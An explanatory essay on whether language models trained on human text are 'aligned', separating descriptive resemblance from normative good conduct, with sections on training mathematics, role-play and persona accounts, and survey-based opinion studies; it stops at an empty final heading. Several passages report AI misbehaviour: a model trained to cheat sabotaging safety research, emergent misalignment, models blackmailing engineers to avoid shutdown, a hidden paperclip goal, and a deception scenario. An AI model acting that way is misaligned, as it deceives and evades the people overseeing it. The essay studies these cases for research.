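# Are AI systems trained on human text aligned with us? The descriptive and the normative senses of alignment

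## What does it mean to say that an AI system is "aligned with us"?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. The word "alignment" took on another use with the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, and their output often resembles what people write, think or choose. Some researchers call that resemblance alignment too. So "this model is aligned with us" can mean that the model's output resembles ours or that the model behaves well, and people who use the phrase do not always make clear which they mean.

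### How developers make a language model

Developers begin with a corpus, the text a model learns from. Much of it comes from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, developers clean this text by deleting duplicates, filtering out some harmful content and trying to improve the balance of topics and sources. A corpus is therefore a selection from human writing.

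Pretraining comes next. A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given the opening of a document, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the piece the writer actually used. It does this by lowering the average of −log p(next piece | preceding text), a penalty that is zero when the model gives the actual next piece a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The procedure runs over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

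The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *The persona selection model*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, compares it to a very sophisticated autocomplete. The training penalty does not depend on whether a passage is true or decent. If the next word in a forum post is cruel, the model scores well by giving that word a high probability.

A base model can already work as a crude assistant if it is given a document laid out as a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, and it writes the assistant's next line. Post-training makes this behavior more dependable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalize others. The reward can come from software where software can check the answer,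 as in mathematics or coding. Elsewhere it is often based on human opinion. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method in four steps: the model generates several answers to a request, paid raters say which they prefer, a separate model learns to predict those preferences, and its scores then serve as the reward. This kind of post-training thus takes a model that pretraining fitted to human writing and fits it to what raters approved.

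### Descriptive and normative

The statement "many people think deception is wrong" is descriptive. A survey could confirm it, and it would stay true even if all those people were mistaken. The statement "deception is wrong" is normative because it concerns how one ought to act, and a survey can't settle it. Philosophers call the distance between the two kinds of statement the is–ought gap. For example, a historian can report that most free citizens of a slaveholding society found slavery acceptable without conceding that it was. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that what people do and believe cannot by itself settle what an AI system ought to do, because people could be wrong.

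Alignment can likewise be descriptive or normative. Descriptive alignment is the degree to which a model's outputs match what some group of people write, judge or do. To measure it, a researcher needs data about the group and a way to score the match. Normative alignment is the degree to which a model acts on norms that people endorse on reflection or that are justified in some other way. To assess it, a researcher needs a standard of good conduct as well as data.

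The terms "descriptive alignment" and "normative alignment" are not standard. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) use "behavioral alignment" for the similarity between models and people, and warn in a footnote that safety researchers use "alignment" for compliance with human preferences and values. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) distinguishes mimetic alignment, which imitates human behavior whether or not it is ethical, from anchored alignment, which ties the system to explicit ethical concepts. These are two methods of giving a system values, whereas descriptive and normative alignment are properties of the finished system, whatever method produced it.

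### What a model can match

The most basic thing a model can match is text, and pretraining trains it to do this. Matching text doesn't mean adopting a single point of view. A good base model continues an encyclopedia article in the style of an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum thread in the style of the forum.

Matching a population's opinions or choices is a narrower matter, and researchers measure it in several ways that can give different results. If 60 percent of a country's adults answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no, a model that always answers yes matches the majority but leaves out the minority. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which compared human and model answers to scenarios about cultural norms and personal preferences, found that a model could choose the option most people chose while missing the rates at which people chose it. Binz and colleagues use a stricter measure,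 the probability a model assigns to each response that individual participants gave in psychology experiments.

A model may also represent human values accurately without acting on them. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) asked models two questions about pairs of people with identical qualifications. In one example, two applicants who differ only in race compete for a single interview slot for a technician's job. Claude Opus 4.6 named the white applicant when asked who was likely to be picked, citing documented discrimination, but named the other applicant when asked who should be picked. The second question required a choice, so the answer is weak evidence of what the model would recommend if a tie were allowed, and people disagree about whether favoring the disadvantaged applicant is fair. Still, the model described employers' habits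 accurately without basing its recommendation on them.

An older thought experiment shows the same separation between understanding human values and acting on them. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that pursues paperclips above everything else. Such a machine might understand human values perfectly well and still act catastrophically, because its decisions take no account of them. The essay goes on to argue that today's language models are different.

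### What a model can be aligned to

Normative accounts of alignment differ mainly over what an AI system should be aligned with. Gabriel considers six candidates, from instructions to moral values, and four broad targets cover most of the options: instructions, preferences, reflective values and justified principles. These targets can call for very different actions, for example when a man with a gambling habit tells a banking assistant to move the month's rent into his betting account.

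If the assistant is aligned with the gambler's instructions, it moves the money. Following instructions literally has gone wrong even in trivial settings. Gabriel cites an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An assistant that aims at what the person intended, as well as what he said, avoids many such failures, but it would still move the gambler's money because he means exactly what he says.

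If the target is the man's revealed preferences, as shown by what he does most months, the assistant again moves the money. Gabriel objects that people choose things that harm them, that some preferences are malicious, and that people who have had few opportunities often learn to want less than they could fairly claim. A revealed preference is also only a fact about behavior, so a model that predicts the man's gambling is to that extent descriptively aligned with him. Preferences become a normative target only when someone adds that the assistant ought to satisfy them.

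Reflective values are those a person would stand by with better information and time to think. In calm moments the man says he wants to stop, so the assistant should hold back, or at least ask. Aligning an assistant with these values is an improvement, but the result still depends on what the person cares about most deeply. As Gabriel notes, following David Hume, someone with full information who reasons efficiently could still have any goal, including cruelty.

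Justified principles are norms supported by good reasons, whether or not the user accepts them. For example, half the rent may belong to the man's partner, whose claim to it would hold whatever he concluded on reflection. It is hard to say which principles are justified because reasonable people hold different moral views. Gabriel proposes looking for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, rather than for the one true moral theory. This approach combines reflective endorsement with justification.

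A model can do well on one of these targets and badly on another, so we can't say whether it is aligned without saying which target we mean. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recommends treating alignment as relative to a stated target, which makes it testable in principle, and cites evidence that improving alignment in one sense can worsen it in another.

### Four combinations

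Since matching people and acting well are different properties, a system can have both, either or neither.

| | Acts well | Acts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches people** | An office robot tidies a room without throwing away anyone's belongings, as nearly any person would. | A hiring assistant recommends the white applicant over an equally qualified one of another race, as employers have often done. |
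| **Differs from people** | A chatbot declines to tell a white lie that many people would think harmless. | A coding assistant sabotages safety research, which very few programmers would do. |

The robot and the hiring assistant are invented cases. Bhargava and colleagues designed their test around the same danger, that a model may not only describe a pattern of discrimination in its predictions but also perpetuate it in its recommendations.

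The white lie example comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe the character Anthropic wants its models to have. Many people think it is acceptable to say they love a gift they dislike. *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should not tell even this kind of lie, partly because it talks with so many people that small dishonesties could badly damage trust. It also acknowledges that Claude may not behave as intended.

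The sabotage did occur in an experiment where Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. The model then sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that learning to cheat led the model to act like the sort of person who cheats, including that person's malice. If so, the model behaved like the villains it had read about and unlike ordinary programmers. The row a system belongs in therefore depends on which people we compare it with.

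Choosing which column a system belongs in requires a moral judgment, whereas its row can be determined from data. A reader who thinks white lies are kind, for example, will want to move the chatbot to the right.

The hiring assistant shows that an AI system can match people without acting well, and the honest chatbot shows that a system can act well without matching people. These examples don't establish how often either happens. Resemblance to people might still make good conduct more likely, but we would need evidence to know whether it does.

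### "Aligned" as the name of a training stage

Much of the technical literature uses "aligned" in another sense, for any model that has been through post-training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, treats alignment as a phase that follows pretraining. *RIDE* (2025), a paper on prompting methods, uses "unaligned" and "base" interchangeably, and adds that unaligned models are not inherently malicious. A footnote in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) similarly defines "aligned" models as those with training beyond next-token prediction.

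This is harmless as shorthand, but it makes some findings sound contradictory. Binz and colleagues report that post-training reduces alignment with human behavior. Since the textbook calls post-trained models "aligned", its vocabulary would turn this finding into the claim that aligned models are less aligned. "Normative" needs the same care. When Shapira and colleagues attribute a "normative bias" to post-trained models, they mean that the models' predictions lean toward behavior that people approve of or that theory recommends, and away from what people do. They don't claim that the models themselves behave well.

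Other authors leave the word undefined. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) applies the political theorist Ernesto Laclau's term "empty signifier", a word with no fixed meaning that different groups can rally around because each gives it its own. The paper lists uses of "alignment" that refer to wants, intentions, idealized preferences, rules of communication and the prevention of human extinction, among others. Almost nobody objects to alignment in such general terms, but people disagree when a developer has to write instructions for raters. Some developers put off settling the meaning even then. One group asked raters how far they agreed that a text was aligned with a human value such as morality, without supplying a definition.

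Reviews of the literature support the complaint. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of 172 papers, found broad agreement on the general idea, but the definitions were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analyzed 94 papers, concludes that researchers have neglected what human values are and whose values should count. One definition, which the review of feedback learning quotes as an example of vagueness, conflates the two senses. It requires a value-aligned system to make decisions "that align with human decisions in similar situations" and that are, in theory, unlikely to be harmful. The hiring assistant meets only the first condition.

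### Who "we" are

"Us" is as open to interpretation as "aligned". In the descriptive sense, it can be any group for which data exist, such as the writers of the corpus (who are not a cross-section of humanity), the adults of one country, or the volunteers in a psychology experiment. In post-training, it is often a small group of people who happened to be available. Kirk and colleagues reviewed work on feedback learning and found that almost all the projects relied on crowdworkers for training or evaluation. In at least 13 papers, the authors themselves did part of the work, such as writing example requests or drafting the principles for a model to follow.

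In the normative sense, "us" means those whose endorsement or interests count. That group may include people who have written nothing and have never been surveyed. Gabriel asks whether it also includes animals and people not yet born. A descriptive comparison that leaves out a group may still be true of everyone else, but excluding a group from the normative "us" is a moral claim that requires a reason.

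## Does learning to predict human text make a model like the people who wrote it?

A model that predicted its corpus perfectly would reproduce every habit of human writing found there, including the proportions in which writers disagree. It would be strongly aligned with the text in the descriptive sense, but less obviously with the people who wrote it, because people do much that they never write down, and a model can predict people well without working the way they do.

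### Why the best predictor copies the corpus

Suppose the same opening occurs many times in the corpus with different continuations. Let P(y) be the share of cases in which continuation y follows, and let Q(y) be the probability the model gives to y. The model incurs a penalty of −log Q(y) each time y turns up, so its average penalty, the cross-entropy, is

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log Q(y)

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. The same quantity can be rewritten as

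H(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) log P(y) + Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The term −Σ P(y) log P(y) is the entropy of the continuations. It measures how much the writers vary and doesn't depend on the model, so training can reduce only the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from predicting Q when the true shares are P.

The divergence can't fall below zero. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t is 1. If we set t = Q(y)/P(y) and average over the continuations, we find that Σ P log (Q/P) is at most ΣQ − ΣP, which is at most zero. The divergence is −Σ P log (Q/P), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only when Q matches P for every continuation. The model with the lowest possible average penalty is therefore the one whose probabilities match the corpus's.

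In this invented example, writers in a corpus discuss whether it is acceptable to read a partner's messages without asking. Seventy percent answer "no", 20 percent "yes" and 10 percent "it depends". If we treat each answer as a single piece of text and measure the penalty in nats, the units that natural logarithms give, three possible models score as follows.

| Probability of "no" / "yes" / "it depends" | Average penalty |
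|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.80 nats |
| 33⅓% / 33⅓% / 33⅓% | 1.10 nats |
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.40 nats |

The top figure is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1). The bottom figure is −(0.7 ln 0.98 + 0.3 ln 0.01). Nearly all of the bottom figure comes from the 30 percent of writers who did not answer "no", because the confident model's loss on each of them is 4.6 nats. The confident model does worse than one that treats the three answers as equally likely.

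The best prediction is 70 percent "no" whether or not reading the messages is acceptable. Even if "no" is the right answer, training penalizes the model for being more one-sided than the writers. In practice, training moves the model toward this prediction but never quite reaches it, because long openings rarely repeat and the model has to generalize from similar passages.

The software produces text by drawing one piece at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the document and repeating the process. If we ask the 70/20/10 model the question in a hundred fresh documents, it will answer "no" about seventy times and "yes" about twenty. The writers as a group answer in similar proportions, but hardly any individual writer would vary this much, because a person who thinks it wrong to read a partner's messages will usually still think so when asked again.

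### Many authors

The shares also depend on context. Suppose the answers came in equal numbers from two web forums. On the first, 95 percent wrote "no", 3 percent "yes" and 2 percent "it depends". On the second, the figures were 45, 37 and 18 percent. The averages are 70, 20 and 10 percent. A model that uses the surrounding text to identify the forum, and adjusts its prediction to match, lowers its average penalty from 0.80 to 0.63 nats.

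Training a model to predict text rewards it for working out who is writing from clues such as spelling, slang, the name of a website or an opinion three paragraphs earlier. The resulting model is a mixture of many authors and can write as any of them once the document indicates which one.

In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) regard a language model as a miniature of society's whole system of shared meanings, including its contradictions. They conclude that even a model without post-training is "already aligned to human values (in concept)". If such a model marked "helping a friend spread fake news" as morally unproblematic, most developers would correct it, but Pock and colleagues suggest that we might first read the answer as a sign of a moral outlook that exists in society.

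The idea that learning to predict human text makes a model like the people who wrote it is consistent with the mathematics of prediction, if it means only that the model represents how those people think. A model that didn't represent how people excuse a friend's lies would be bad at predicting what they write. But a concept of fairness that covers every use of the word also covers the self-serving uses, and having the concept doesn't favor one way of acting over another.

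### What text leaves out

A corpus records what people chose to write. Someone who has read a partner's messages has a reason to keep quiet about it, or to write a long post explaining why their case was different. The 70 percent who wrote "no" could come from a population in which most people have read a partner's messages. Detective fiction has far more murders per character than any real town has per resident, and a model trained to predict that text will reproduce the genre's murder rate when it continues a detective story.

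Much writing is also a poor record of how its author thinks from moment to moment, because people revise for hours or days and the finished page shows few of their false starts. Other writing depends on things outside the writer. The results section of a chemistry paper reports what happened in the laboratory, so a model would have to know something about chemistry, as well as about the people who wrote the paper, to predict it well.

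### Predictors and imitators

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models.) Training on human writing therefore need not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633, but a model predicting the page is given 8,633 first and must factor it to predict what comes next.

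Nonsense and mistakes are also harder to predict than to produce. Anyone can make up a string of silly words, but giving the last word a 20 percent chance in advance would take extraordinary knowledge of the speaker. Similarly, a predictor has to know which error a person is about to make. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes accurately on stage. Her performance would not show that she was equally error-prone. He concludes that, because the training task is both different from being human and harder, it would be surprising if models ended up thinking the way humans do.

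Readers who replied to the essay mostly accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but disputed the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from this. One objected that the title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument concerns only the task they are trained on. The same reader noted that if the issue is whether models think differently from us, the difference in task matters and its difficulty is irrelevant. A model of limited size also doesn't learn everything that training rewards. For example, no model learns to factor very large numbers just because a web page lists some with their factors.

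The argument still shows that a model whose output matches ours need not produce it the way we do, but it does not show that the model's process is alien. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) points out that humans are also predictors at one level of description, since brains predict upcoming sensory input. We don't infer from this that a person's thoughts are only predictions of sense data. We therefore can't judge how human a model is from its training task alone, and have to look at what models do and what goes on inside them.

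### Simulators and role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an influential description of base models as playing roles. When a base model serves as a crude assistant by continuing a dialogue, the most likely next line is whatever the assistant described in the document would reply, so the model plays the role of that assistant.

Shanahan and colleagues think a base model is more like an improviser, who discovers the character while performing, than an actor who has studied the part beforehand. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot will name an object consistent with all its replies. If the user regenerates that last answer, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent.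 It had a range of candidates that each reply narrowed, rather than one object chosen at the start.

Characters work the same way on this account. The text so far is always compatible with many possible speakers, and the model's probabilities blend them. Shanahan and colleagues borrow the terms "simulator" and "simulacra" from a pseudonymous 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong. The simulator is the base model together with the software that draws text from it, and the simulacra are the characters that appear in the text. If anything has beliefs and goals, it is the characters. For example, a chatbot whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup final may say that France are the reigning champions. It is then playing an honest, well-informed person of 2018, and there is no separate believer behind the character to be mistaken.

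On this view, the character resembles a person, rather than the model that plays it, and the character may owe as much to novels and films as to real people. Shanahan and colleagues say that users who provoke a chatbot into making threats learn that the model can play nasty characters, which is to be expected of something trained on so much human behavior. In their view, this doesn't reveal the model's true self, because the model has no authentic voice of its own.

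All of this concerns base models. According to the paper, reinforcement learning may blur the line between simulator and character, and in 2023 it was unclear how this training affected the role-play account.

### Persona selection

Anthropic's persona selection model (2026) extends the same idea to assistants that have been through post-training. The essay doesn't present the basic picture as new and lists Shanahan and colleagues among its forerunners. According to the essay, pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge number of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems from science fiction. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

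A calculation with invented numbers shows how such evidence could work. Let the model start with a 90 percent probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and 10 percent that it is a malicious one. The honest programmer puts a security hole in 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests, and the malicious one in 50 percent. By Bayes' rule, one training example containing a hole raises the probability of malice to

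(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 85 percent

If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps to teach a security class, both programmers would be equally likely to supply it, so the example would leave the probability at 10 percent.

Experiments fit this pattern surprisingly well. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests, and the models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world. Models did not change in this way when the training requests openly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

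Models' internal activity also provides evidence. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly controls this kind of spreading misbehavior and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how far a model is acting as the Assistant. It also exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional human characters. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant largely out of people the model had already read about.

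Learning to predict human text also makes a model partly like the fictional machines people have written about. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, which is the goal of Bostrom's imagined machine. Anthropic finds it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal.

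Anthropic acknowledges several limits to the evidence. Current tools may be better at finding patterns that carry over from pretraining than at finding new ones, which would make post-training seem more like a selection among existing patterns than it is. Post-trained models do contain some patterns that their base models lack, though these made up under 1 percent in one study. Some behavior is also hard to attribute to any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologized and reversed itself. Anthropic guesses that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character. That may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to refute if it can explain any behavior unlike a human's as a failed portrayal.

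### The saint and the villain

Cosmos Institute holds that models absorb human norms from text, but raises an objection to its own view. A perfect simulator of our moral life could produce any part of it, including the worst, so the ability to simulate norms doesn't mean that the norms constrain it. Similarly, an actor who can play both a saint and a villain isn't a saint just because he can play one. The objection succeeds against base models, because the same weights will continue a sermon or a ransom note, and training rewards doing both well. The Institute answers that the simulator has still absorbed the structure that makes post-training work, which largely concedes the point about base models.

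The public doesn't deal with every character a model can imitate. In January 2023 an essay on Astral Codex Ten, crediting the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, described ChatGPT as a simulator playing a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback still quotes the essay's summary that the trained model "only ever simulates one character". We judge people by the character they have rather than the ones they could imitate, and perhaps we should judge an assistant the same way.

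The analogy with acting is also weaker than it looks. A human actor has a character of their own, which may be better or worse than the role. If Shanahan and colleagues are right, a base model has no such character behind the roles it plays. So the objection shows that being able to play a good character doesn't make a model good, but it gives no reason to suspect that a bad character lies behind the role. If a model played one part in every situation, including situations unlike any in its training, it would be hard to say what more having that character could require. The reply therefore depends on whether the model does only ever play that part.

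Some evidence suggests that the Assistant character influences a model even when the model writes in someone else's voice. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message announcing a coin flip. Heads would mean a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model tends to choose, and tails would mean a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favored the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent. We would not expect the Assistant's preferences to affect the user's text if the model were like an actor who keeps the role separate from everything else.

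Assistants also show a narrower range than people do. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to 1,280 situations described on Reddit. It defined five kinds of adviser, according to how comforting or challenging a reply is and whether it helps the person see the situation realistically and make an informed decision. Human replies varied systematically with the situation. Those of the three leading models tested varied less, which the paper calls persona collapse. This supports the claim that a deployed assistant is one character rather than many. But a good adviser comforts someone in crisis and challenges someone in denial, so an assistant that treats them alike is consistent without being wise. It is also less like the Reddit users than a faithful predictor of their replies would be.

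Other findings count against stability. The research on the Assistant Axis found that some conversations, such as emotional ones, could move a model away from its usual region and toward behavior unlike the Assistant's. In its account of persona vectors (patterns of internal activity that control character traits), Anthropic notes that for a short time xAI's chatbot Grok sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Anthropic calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. It is hard to tell whether those models had dropped the Assistant character or whether that character was never quite what their developers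 intended.

The trend over time is unclear. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist (2026) reports that the personas of newer assistants, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, feel less coherent than those of older ones, even though the newer models are more capable, and that older models wrote more uniformly and generically. These are one experienced user's impressions. They are compatible with the Reddit results, because a new model can be more varied than its predecessors and still much less varied than a crowd of people.

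Assistants can also still produce the other kinds of text they learned in pretraining. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. Asking an assistant to repeat a single word many times has made it produce text resembling its pretraining data instead. On balance, deployed assistants have a strong default character that is more than superficial, but unusual input can still displace it.

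A model that simulates only honest characters could still mislead people. Anthropic imagines a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be well informed but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could learn to simulate an honest Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, so neither character lies in the second case. The user is still deceived, and studying the characters of Alice and Bob would not have predicted it.

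## Whose opinions and judgments do language models reproduce, and how closely?

An assistant with a stable default character tends to answer questions about politics, religion and morality in much the same way no matter who asks. Researchers have compared such answers with opinion surveys and with people's moral judgments. Models usually match some populations, often rich Western ones, more closely than others, and they reproduce the most common view better than the range of views. The apparent closeness of the match depends heavily on how it is measured.

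### How researchers score a match

One method compares the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers. Suppose a survey question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and the people of a country choose them in the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. A model that has no information about the country gives each option 25 percent. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the share of answers that would have to change for them to match, which here is 20 percent.

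The Wasserstein distance, W, also counts how far along the scale each answer would have to move, so mistaking "strongly agree" for "agree" costs less than mistaking it for "strongly disagree". In the example it is 0.5 steps per respondent. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned this distance into a score that later studies have reused. For a question with N options,

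score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the researchers average the result over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1. The model that spread its answers evenly scores 0.83, and a model that reversed the country's opinions, answering 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, would still score 0.67. A score above 0.8 therefore means little until we know what an uninformed guess would score.

Studies of moral judgment often use correlation instead. People rate how wrong or good various acts are, and the researcher checks whether the model also gives higher ratings to the acts that people rate higher on average. The correlation coefficient, r, equals 1 whenever the two sets of ratings fall on a rising straight line, however steep. A model can therefore exaggerate every judgment without lowering r. In this invented example, ratings run from −5 (very wrong) to 5 (very good).

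| Act | People's average | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a lost wallet | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Gossiping about a friend | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Eating lunch alone | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Holding a door open | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Visiting a sick neighbor | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Here the correlation is r = 22 / √(10 × 48.8) ≈ 0.996. But the model's rating of a typical act differs from the people's average by 1.6 points, and its ratings of the good and bad acts are at least twice as extreme as theirs.

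Researchers can also check, case by case, whether the model gives the same verdict as most people. This measure doesn't reflect how large the minority was.

What a score measures depends on how researchers obtain the model's answers. They can have the model play a survey respondent many times and count the replies, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first approach emulation and the second estimation, and argues that confusing them explains much of the disagreement between published results. Emulation tests whether the model's own answers vary as people's do, while estimation tests how well it can predict the distribution of people's answers.

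### Which countries the models resemble

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared eight models with the latest round of the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and territories with more than 1,000 respondents in each. It used 144 opinion questions and had each model state a percentage for every option. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, made by a Chinese company, scored 0.817 for China, lower than its 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile. It scored 0.786 for Egypt and 0.788 for Myanmar.

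The range of scores in which a model can show any knowledge is narrow, so these numbers are less impressive than they look. On 59 economic questions that the Pew Research Center put to Americans, Grief-Albert and colleagues' figures imply that spreading answers evenly across the options would score about 0.81 on the same scale, and Claude Opus 4.6's estimates about 0.91. The questions and populations differ from those of the World Values Survey, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a gap of 0.11 between the United States and Egypt is large. When the request for percentages doesn't name a country, it is also ambiguous, because the model may be guessing how people in general would answer rather than expressing a view.

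Liu and colleagues found that asking questions in the local language improved the match in over 82 percent of comparisons across ten countries. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850, and it reached 0.883 when they also told the model to answer as a Chinese person.

Results were less encouraging for moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' verdicts on dilemmas changed with the language of the prompt, but were only sparsely and inconsistently linked to the values of that language's speakers. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested one multilingual model on civic and moral questions and found that its answers also varied with the language but did not preserve the moral differences between countries. The answers best matched those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

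"Western" is still too simple a description of how models answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents into five types by values such as self-direction and power. Current models are closest to the type most common in South America and Eastern Europe. A different type is most common in English-speaking countries and also has many members in East Asia.

A model can evidently describe a country's people, such as Iranians, well without answering as they would. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) measured how far GPT-5.5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen placed 40 countries from their latest positions in the World Values Survey. Averaged over the four models, the most accurate placement was Iran's, with an error of 0.09, followed by those of Brazil and Kyrgyzstan. The least accurate was Thailand's, at 0.40, followed by those of South Korea and Japan,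 both rich democracies.

### The earlier studies

Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 study found that the views models expressed differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ over climate change. Telling a model to answer as someone from a given group did not remove the gap. The models represented some groups especially poorly, including widowed people and people over 65.

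Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to many countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They asked a single Anthropic model 2,556 questions from Pew and the World Values Survey and recorded the probability it gave each option. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. It could also be far more one-sided than any of these populations. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it.

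Asking the model how a Russian would answer moved its responses toward those of Russians, but often too far. In both Russia and the United States, about 31 percent of people said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when answering for Russia. Durmus and colleagues suspect the model had learned a superficial association between Russia and conservative values.

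Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model closer to speakers of those languages. Liu and colleagues later found the opposite, but they used newer models and the survey's own translations, and they asked the models for percentages instead of reading off probabilities. Any of these changes could explain the difference.

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) objected to calling a model's answers "human" without saying which humans they resemble. They drew 1,000 answers per question from OpenAI's GPT and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. For each country, they calculated how strongly GPT's answers correlated with the national averages. Among the 49 countries with data on cultural distance from the United States, the correlation tended to be weaker in more distant countries (r = −0.70).

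A test of thinking style gave a similar result. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard because both belong to one category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo because the two are used together. Over 20 such sets, GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. A model can still differ substantially from the population it most resembles. Atari and colleagues also found that on some dimensions of the survey data GPT was an outlier, unlike any country.

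The same models can imitate political camps within a country. Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, had models justify moral verdicts as a liberal or a conservative, then counted words associated with five moral concerns. Research on Americans suggests that liberals appeal mainly to care and fairness, while conservatives also appeal to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Of the 60 differences Simmons measured, 49 were in the expected direction, and the 11 exceptions were all tiny. When a model was given no political identity, its choice of moral vocabulary was further from the human consensus than a typical individual's was.

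### What a high correlation can hide

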